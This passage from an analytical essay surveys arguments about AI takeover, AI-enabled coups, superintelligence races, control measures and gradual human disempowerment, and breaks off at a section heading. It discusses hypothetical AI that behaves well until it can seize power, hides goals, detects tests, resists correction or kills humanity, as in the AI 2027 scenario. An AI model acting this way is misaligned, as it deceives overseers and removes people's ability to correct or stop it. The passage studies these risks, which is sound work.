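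This explanation makes the comparison with AI more worrying. Omanis lacked the bargaining power of taxpayers but could still threaten to rebel, whereas a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might have nothing to fear from a rebellion, leaving people with neither means of enforcement. Norway, by contrast, avoided the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its voters can still decide how the government uses the money, but only because officials and soldiers would accept the result of an election.

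One reader of the essays doubted the standard account of the resource curse, since Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that institutions made the difference. Another expected a coup, propaganda or lobbying to remove people's control long before the economic effects did, because those effects seemed too weak and slow. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. This version of their argument is more persuasive, because a government that needs its workers has to worry about a general strike after a coup, even if it controls every soldier. If no one seizes power, the result would be gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people.

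### How this differs from an AI takeover

An AI-enabled coup leaves a small group of people in power, backed by an AI aligned with them. Everyone else's strikes, lawsuits and rebellions fail just as they would after an AI takeover.

People would still have more protection under human rulers than under an AI. Human rulers need breathable air and food, so they have little reason to make the Earth uninhabitable. They may have friends and relatives among the people they rule, and they can feel shame. They also grow old and quarrel over who should succeed them, which has ended many dictatorships. AI could weaken that last protection, because an army of machines might keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions.

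People could be worse than a misaligned AI in other ways. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to persecute a religion or make people praise it. A dictator might want to do both, and could use AI to check every private conversation for dissent.

### An obedient AI lowers one risk and can raise another

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use this comparison to raise a problem for AI safety. They consider AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AI of this kind might take power for itself, but people could order an aligned one to take power for them. People who want to use AI to dominate the world need it to follow their plan, so making AI more reliable removes an obstacle to misuse.

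Better training lowers the overall risk of a takeover only if it reduces one risk by more than it raises the other. Suppose an unreliable AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over and a 2 percent chance of letting a small group do so, for a combined risk of 22 percent. Better training might change these chances to 5 and 10 percent, lowering the combined risk to 15 percent. But if the people in charge were ruthless enough to raise the chance of a coup to 25 percent, the combined risk would be 30 percent, higher than it was without the training.

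Like the critics of instrumental convergence in the previous section, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that misaligned AI would generally gain by seizing extreme power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, and that more power is nearly always useful for such goals. They present their view as credible but not established. Even if Sharadin is right, the risk of misuse remains, because people have often wanted extreme power.

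Giving everyone an obedient AI doesn't remove the problem, since any one of the owners could try to subjugate the rest. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think AI could in principle be aligned without increasing the risk of misuse, although they argue that many current techniques plausibly increase it. They recommend good governance above all, along with making AI harder to manipulate and using control methods that limit the damage a misaligned AI can do.

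Developers could try to avoid both dangers by building an AI that does most of what its users ask but refuses to help anyone seize power. This refusal can conflict with corrigibility, which developers also want and which means that the AI accepts correction even when it could resist. If the AI accepts correction from anyone who controls its training, a plotter can retrain it to stop refusing, but if it resists that retraining, it might also resist an honest attempt to fix a mistake. Developers could require several independent people to approve any change to the AI's rules about power. That would make a coup harder, though it again depends on people who are willing to refuse.

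### Racing to be the state that dominates

The small group could also be a whole country, which is small relative to the rest of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. That year a US congressional commission recommended that the US try to acquire AI with general intelligence before anyone else, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

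In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this proposal and argue that they count against it. The case for racing depends on the assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. The advance would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one or interrupt it. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost decisively.

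But if all that is true, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but the argument assumes they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case the racing state could well lose.

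Winning would bring two further dangers. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it, and its developers would be most likely to lose control of it during a sudden jump in capability. If they kept control, the few people directing it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project meant to protect democracy could end it, particularly if the government had built the AI quickly and in secret.

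Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. This table gives one possible set of values for the outcomes to one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections that make each side more confident of the other's restraint could therefore be enough to stop the race. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would do better by racing whatever it believed about its rival, and inspections would help only if someone punished cheating. The dispute over racing is therefore largely about whether victory is worth more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman have a strong case that it isn't,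 if the winner might lose control of its AI or its democracy.

They are less convincing about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms control has worked before. But companies might reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, in the same data centres that serve their customers. An inspector would then have to judge what a data centre was doing, which is much harder than finding it.

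By October 2026 the debate had moved on to cases in which no state can be sure of a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races to superintelligence could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. They note that President Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but think that China does not yet appear bent on racing, and that a US race could push it to do so.

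In their account, war could start even if no one has a winning weapon. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two countries may each believe they are stronger. One may enter a crisis not knowing that hackers have compromised its systems. Each may also fear that the other's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down all its missiles. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the other side's countermeasures, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to launch its own weapons.

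This makes the case against racing harder to dismiss, because that case holds even if racing never brings the hoped-for advantage. It also supports different advice. Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on an agreement that states can verify, while Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with other countries. A government that would suffer from losing control of its AI has a reason to prevent it whatever its rivals do.

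### Whether the owners would keep the power

All these plans for seizing or sharing power assume that someone can own it. Anthony Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He denies this assumption in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "less and less bestow power" and increasingly absorb it. The institute's newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), presents the essay as correcting the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth.

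Aguirre says people have meaningful control of an AI if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons to think they could not do this with a superintelligence. Trying to control it would put people in a contest with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Even if it were perfectly aligned, it would think too fast and in too complex a way for people to supervise it meaningfully. And competition would push companies to hand over decisions to AI before they had built adequate controls.

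He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the rest of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the company needs a decision every hour of its own time, the chief executive has 72 seconds to make each one, with no breaks. Even well-meaning employees can find ways to work around their boss. The analogy is "quite persuasive", according to *Import AI 435* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is one of the companies building the AI that worries Aguirre.

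The analogy shows that the chief executive would make few decisions, but not that they would lose control of the company. Shareholders usually meet once a year and understand little of what a large firm does each day, yet they can dismiss its directors because courts and police would remove any who refused to leave. The owner of a superintelligence would need a similar means of enforcement. If other people or independent AI systems could still shut down or replace the superintelligence, the owner could delegate nearly everything to it and remain in charge.

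If nothing could make the AI obey its owner, the owner would be in the same position as everyone else in step 4 of the argument, because their orders would count only if the AI chose to follow them. A reliably loyal AI might keep following them for a very long time. A dictatorship could therefore be stable even though its dictator had no means of controlling the AI, and the dictator might never notice this lack of control. Aguirre's argument that people can't control a superintelligence doesn't show that the AI would disobey its owner. The AI would also have to be misaligned, or become so later.

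A ruler is more likely to lose control if they keep replacing their AI with more capable versions, as rivals might force them to do. If each new version has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal and too strong to stop, the ruler has about a one in three chance of losing control within 20 versions. If the chance is 10 percent each time, the overall risk rises to nearly nine in ten. A ruler with no rivals could stop at an AI capable enough to police the population but weak enough for its operators to understand. Aguirre allows that developers might keep control of a superintelligence if they expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that it would behave as intended, but he says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. A coup plotter in a hurry is unlikely to take these precautions.

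One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a coup could give the AI a chance to seize power. Plotters who use AI because they can't rely on people have to trust the AI, and they can't easily use those same people to watch it. The reader accepted that if a plotter did end up in power, this would be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AI could have kept the power for itself. But it would be weak evidence about later versions. To keep those in check, the ruler would need engineers and guards who could switch them off even if they resisted, and would have to keep listening to what the engineers and guards wanted.

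## The claim that AI will fit into society under human control

The integration claim is that existing society, markets and law will absorb AI while people stay in control of it. If this is true no matter how capable AI becomes, step 2 of the argument from domination is false. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Apart from their objection that capability is not power, they argue that people adopt new technology slowly and have many ways to control it.

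"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it predicts that AI will transform the economy over several decades. It also recommends that people treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who switched from steam to electricity gained little until they had rearranged their buildings and the work, and better motors would not have sped up that reorganisation much.

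Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are external. For example, an AI with a better design would still have to meet a hospital's licensing rules.

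Caution slows the adoption of AI most where mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because their makers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

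Surveys mostly fit this picture. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By late 2026, about a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. Meanwhile, the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months.

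AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and other forecasters, objects that such averages describe the wrong people, because the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Few hospitals bought advanced prediction tools, but the paper cites a study finding that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys apparently measured different kinds of use.

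Which survey is closer to the truth hardly matters for the argument from domination. The AI Futures Project thinks the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have few regulations to slow them and are very good at using their own products. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90 percent of its own code. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of a hostile AI.

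Slow adoption still helps people by keeping the off switch a credible means of enforcement for longer. While the economy doesn't yet rely on AI, people can switch it off with little disruption.

### Control without trust

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan predicts that most work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work. He recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. Current projections show the profession growing for decades.

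People can supervise an AI without approving everything it does. Auditors can check it before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring systems can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can follow the principle of least privilege, giving it only the access its job requires. They also use fail-safes, which leave a system in a safe state when something breaks, and circuit breakers, which halt it when its activity passes a set limit.

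Suppose a hospital uses an AI to pay its bills. The AI can pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time but can't add new ones. A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total reaches $50,000, and a fail-safe stops them if the monitoring software fails. Even if the AI tried to ruin the hospital, the hospital could lose at most $50,000 a day, and only by overpaying companies that might return the money.

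None of these measures requires the AI to be honest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They would also strengthen defenses against misused AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies fix their software. They prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to restricting which models companies may release. Restrictions rely on a single point of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

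This approach works as long as supervisors can recognise a mistake and the AI can't get around the limits. People can take years to notice that the first condition has failed. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner in a human-computer chess team had become useless by about 2013, but the former world champion Garry Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that such a team would beat the strongest computer alone. If the same happened in other work, supervisors could keep their jobs for years after they had stopped catching mistakes.

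The AI Futures Project doubts the second condition. It values control while AI is close to human level, because control gives people time to find something better. But it thinks controlling a far more capable AI would be like defending against a foreign intelligence service rather than an ordinary criminal. A good password stops most criminals. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. By this analogy, developers need an AI that doesn't want to defeat the controls.

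### Where the two claims conflict

The integration claim and the argument from domination can both be true, at different times. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but institutions can still correct it. The argument from domination concerns AI so capable that institutions no longer can. A flood wall that has held back every flood up to four metres may still fail at six. Similarly, evidence that AI has been harmless so far gives only limited support to the claim that it will be safe at every level of capability.

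Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but not for computers. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls their framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Someone could agree with all of this and still accept step 2.

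They disagree with step 2 when they say that the limits on AI would hold even if it improved itself. Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) gives Narayanan's reason, that an AI's power depends partly on its environment, which "is something that we control". According to step 2, people would lose that control to a sufficiently capable AI. The hospital's payment limits are outside the AI's control as long as the administrators set them independently. If the administrators start asking the AI what the limits should be, or the AI learns to break into the software that enforces them, the limits no longer constrain it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to persuade governments to cut regulations, which would weaken limits in much the same way.

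Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This doesn't fully answer step 2, because that step doesn't depend on superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about when to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan beyond the world they describe, because they think people will be better able to plan once they live in it. The AI Futures Project answers that people often regret such delays. For example, bacteria now resist many antibiotics because doctors prescribed them too freely decades ago. The objection is especially strong if AI could make human objections irrelevant, because people would have to prepare while they could still enforce their decisions.

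Other sceptics doubt that AI companies will ever get that far. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design their own successors as a trope from the 1960s. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI taking a common technology, adding dangerous features and removing restrictions. If companies carry on like this, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks ordinary safety practices would prevent the mayhem.

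Newport's explanation of the attack is plausible and supports the integration claim, since better testing would probably have stopped the attack. His dismissal of self-improvement looked weaker two months later, in November, when Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cited METR's assessment that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. That doesn't show that superintelligence will follow, because the speed-up could run out, but it is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

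### Why smooth integration is weak evidence

Suppose that for the next ten years AI helps cure diseases, people correct its mistakes, and it causes no serious accident. This would be very good news, but it would reveal little about whether a later AI would dominate people. An honest treasurer and one who plans to empty the account when it reaches a million dollars both keep perfect books until then. An AI that wanted power would likewise have a reason to behave well until it could take it.

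*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes an AI like this. In one ending, a superintelligence waits until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and sends the stock market soaring, then kills everyone in 2030 because people have become an obstacle. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime sceptic of such forecasts, retells the story in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

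Years of smooth integration should only slightly lower someone's estimate of the risk that an AI will dominate people. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, in 100 of which an AI eventually does so. Suppose integration first goes smoothly in 90 of those 100, because the AI waits before acting, and in 882 (98 percent) of the other 900. An AI then goes on to dominate people in 90 of the 972 futures with smooth integration. Someone who started with a probability of 10 percent should therefore lower it only to about 9.3 percent.

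In this example, both good and bad news change the probability of domination. Integration goes badly in 28 of the 1,000 futures, and 10 of those end in domination, so serious trouble would raise the probability from 10 percent to about 36 percent. A decade of cures and obedience would lower it only a little, because nearly everyone expected that outcome. A critic can object that if such good news might only mean that the AI is waiting, believers in the danger never have to admit a mistake. That objection would be right only about someone who became more worried whether the AI behaved well or badly.

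The critic could also question the assumption that integration would go smoothly in 90 of the 100 bad futures. The first AIs to seek power might be clumsy or impatient, and people might catch them. Ten good years would lower the probability to 5.4 percent if integration went smoothly in only 50 of those futures, and to 1.1 percent if it did in only 10. Good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from models too weak to plan a long deception or recognise a test, and it becomes weaker evidence as models improve at both. The record so far isn't perfectly smooth either, since it includes the attack on Hugging Face.

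Believers in integration can also be hard to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns the effects of AI and not its capabilities. But in a footnote to their guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better one.

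More useful evidence would come from events that are much likelier under one view than the other:

| Observation | Which view it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and hospitals switch off an AI they use heavily and recover within days | Integration | People can still afford to use the off switch |
| Capable models pass up a chance to gain power that they believe is real and unobserved | Integration | A patient AI would be tempted to take it |
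| Auditors reliably find goals that other researchers have hidden in models | Integration | An AI could no longer hide a bad goal by waiting |
| Copies of an AI keep running for months while governments try to remove them | Domination | Several means of enforcement have failed together |
| A court orders a change to an AI and nobody can carry it out | Domination | The law has stopped working against that AI |
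| AI research by AIs produces a large jump in capability within weeks | Domination | Institutions have little time to respond |

Some evidence for the domination argument might come too late to act on. Other observations could mislead, since a model might pass up a chance to gain power because it detected that it was being tested. Figures on office use of AI or economic growth would be much less informative, because they could look the same whether or not people would later lose control.

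The AI Futures Project compares waiting for certainty about AI to waiting for it in the early weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020, some observers pointed to the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, while others thought a global pandemic was too speculative because it required unproven assumptions. The example shows that being unsure about a danger is different from having evidence of safety. But false alarms are also common, and one well-chosen example can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

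### What a sceptic can concede

Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks none of their arguments is decisive. In his view, they show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, become less powerful and more uneven, and change the world more gradually than its more excited forecasters expect. The best of the arguments are consistent with the direction of change these forecasters predict. He also notes that these forecasters have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, people with a strong forecasting record gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

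He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the forecasters might be right, and that governments and the public should give this possibility considerable weight. That seems reasonable, but a sceptic who disputes only speed and scale still disagrees with the forecasters substantially. Step 2 requires an AI to defeat all the means of enforcement together. A very capable but uneven AI might break into almost any network and still depend on people to repair its power supply. If AI capabilities levelled off there, the forecasters would have been right about the direction of progress, but step 2 would never come true. Slower progress would also give people more time to prepare, though this would help only if they used it.

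### Losing influence without a takeover

AI could fit into society and still leave people powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work to run. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

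Wages and other payments for work make up about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. But a company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may outperform one that waits for managers to approve each decision, so competition pushes all companies to hand more decisions to AI. As AI replaces workers, they earn less, so companies have less reason to make things for them. Young people also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the replacement harder to reverse.

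People might not notice this while they were getting richer. Suppose they receive 60 units of an economy's 100 units of income. The economy then grows tenfold while their income doubles, to 120 of 1,000. They can buy far more entertainment and medicine, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent. If the price of land has also risen tenfold, they can afford only a fifth as much of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between people losing influence relative to AI and people becoming unable to meet their basic needs. In this example, the first could lead to the second if land, energy or food became too expensive.

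**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, which would let such ideas spread with less help from people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posted conversations and newspaper stories about it became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

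Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and larger audiences than ever, though their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. The previous section described how AI could remove the first two needs. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI drafts and interprets most legislation, the rules may become so complicated that citizens can't use them without AI. An official who sees that a rule is cruel can sometimes bend it, but an automated office may have nobody who can. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what to propose, how to write it and what existing law meant.

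These changes could reinforce each other. If people lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent for money on a state that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues say this only moves the burden from the economy to politics. Companies that profit from AI can also pay for lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier.

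The most natural objection is that earlier technologies displaced workers and still left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those technologies automated narrow tasks or made people more productive, so employers and governments still needed people. AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs the economy creates. This answer depends on AI doing almost everything, because if even a few essential jobs could be done only by people, the workers in them would have a great deal of bargaining power.

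People might also see what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each step would benefit whoever took it, and that a company or country that refused might fall behind. This is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't prove that people would fail. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would give voters time to act, and officials and soldiers would still be people for most of that time. Competition between states is harder to deal with, because voters in one country can't make its rivals slow down.

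Loyal AI would not necessarily prevent the problem either. Thousands of AIs could each manage one company's investments exactly as its owners asked, and together move land and energy away from ordinary people. A loyal AI could warn its owner about this, which is a good reason to want one. But the owner would face the same competitive pressure as before, since one company that held back would mostly lose business to the rest.

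*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. That assumption is open to doubt. If millions of people lost their wages, AI companies might lose customers and face riots or hostile governments before they had replaced the people they depended on. Progress might then slow or stop while people still had enough influence to change course. Kulveit and colleagues' case is therefore stronger if AI companies can sell mainly to governments and each other.

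Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment might leave nobody in charge. If villagers objected to a new data centre, the AIs used by the company, the planning office and the bank might each have followed their instructions, and perhaps nobody would have both the authority and the understanding to stop the project. Step 4 would not describe the villagers' position, because there might be no powerful party to persuade.

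Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. They suggest first measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much popular media people still create. These figures could be misleading if researchers counted a manager who approves every AI recommendation as a human decision-maker. It would also help to record how often people overrule the AI and whether the company then follows their decision.

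## Whether a benevolent AI that cannot be overruled would still dominate people

Suppose the villagers who object to a data centre do have someone to persuade. One AI manages all the land in the region and nobody can overrule it, but it cares about people. It reads their letter, agrees with them and builds somewhere else. In twenty years it has never treated anyone badly.

This AI is harmless only in the way that a tame tiger is harmless if it has never bitten anyone. A house cat is harmless in a different sense, because it couldn't kill people if it tried. As in step 4 of the argument from domination, the villagers' objection counted because the AI chose to heed it. If the AI always chooses well, it isn't obvious that the villagers have lost anything.

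### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work implies that people under a benevolent AI they cannot overrule have lost their freedom. He has revived republicanism, an idea from ancient Rome in which a slave is unfree however much the master allows. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) equates freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other".

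*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. Interference includes removing an option, making it more burdensome, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

The standard example is a slave whose kind master nearly always leaves him alone but could start whipping him at any time. The slave's life may get better each year as he learns how to keep his master in a good mood. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, he would already be largely free, and this skill would make him freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* presents these results as reasons to reject that view of freedom.

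Power over someone isn't always domination. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob interferes when he refuses her a drink, but on her instructions. Pettit thinks laws can be compatible with freedom in much the same way, if citizens share equally in controlling the state.

Andrea, however, could call a locksmith if Bob kept the keys for good. If nobody could open the cupboard without him, he would follow her instructions only for as long as he chose. An AI that nobody can overrule is in the same position, even if it takes instructions from people every day.

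Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, is concerned with protecting basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, rather than with preventing every petty interference. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. People can be dominated without knowing it, but the dominating party has to know that it has the power. On this account, an AI that hadn't yet realised it could defeat every check on it would not dominate anyone, though people would lose their freedom as soon as it found out.

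### Well-kept pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and never give it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to this prospect. Many researchers hope to build a friendly superintelligence that keeps caring about people. Sparrow argues that if they succeed, people would be like the pets of a kind owner. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

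Sparrow considers several ways in which an AI's friendliness might be enough to prevent domination. He argues that an AI that interfered only when doing so served people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, whose power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be better, but citizens must also be able to check a government when they reject its reasons, ultimately by overthrowing it, and the argument assumes that nobody could overthrow the AI.

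The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to act against people. He admits that this stretches republican ideas to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree if the AI could harm them should it want to, and free only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this design on a superintelligence, or that a system with such limits would count as an agent. An AI with a fixed but slightly wrong idea of what was good for people would also be dangerous.

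By Sparrow's standard, even a corrigible AI would leave people dependent on its willingness to be corrected, unless they also had some way to stop it. It would still be far better for them than an incorrigible one, much as a master who can be persuaded is better than one who can't.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to stop the research that might produce it. His argument depends on step 2, which he takes from the literature on superintelligence without defending it. If people could keep even one effective means of enforcement, a friendly AI could be a very capable servant instead of an owner.

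### Three kinds of disempowerment

Being unable to overrule an AI is only one way people could lose power to it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation.

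Bales warns against assuming that people lose power whenever AI gains it. When a researcher cures a cancer, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns this ability to get things done, and showing that anyone else would lose by it takes a further argument. Power over others is also not always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and which positions they play, but the players consent to this and benefit from it.

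| Kind | What it requires | Would it happen under a kind AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination, power unused | AI could control people without answering to them | Yes, if nobody could overrule it |
| Domination, power used | AI gains by controlling people, most plausibly where force works better than trade | Perhaps, if it forced people to do what was good for them |
| Incapacitation | AI wants so much that it takes the resources or labour people need to live well | Probably not |
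| Disenfranchisement | AI wants to shape civilisation on a large scale and is able to | Quite possibly |

Bales mostly assumes that the AI doesn't care about people, so the last column extends his categories to one that does.

An AI would control people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it only if its abilities fell within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. An AI far above that zone might have no reason to give people orders, but it could still incapacitate them by taking their land and energy if its goals were nearly unlimited. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a reason to do this, unlike one whose goal is to give good advice on a single share purchase in the next minute.

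People can be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI builds a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. They would run their own affairs well but have no say in nearly everything else that happened.

He concludes that predicting the most radical forms of disempowerment requires extremely strong assumptions about AI's power and goals. If Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are right, the case is fairly strong, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. AI has become much more capable since he wrote in 2024, which makes some of the assumptions about its power easier to believe. There is much less evidence of AI with unlimited goals, even after the attack on Hugging Face.

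These doubts are least reassuring about domination through unused power, because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Bales himself thinks this kind of domination would plausibly follow if capable AI systems became numerous and controlled crucial military and economic systems.

### Putting a superintelligence in office

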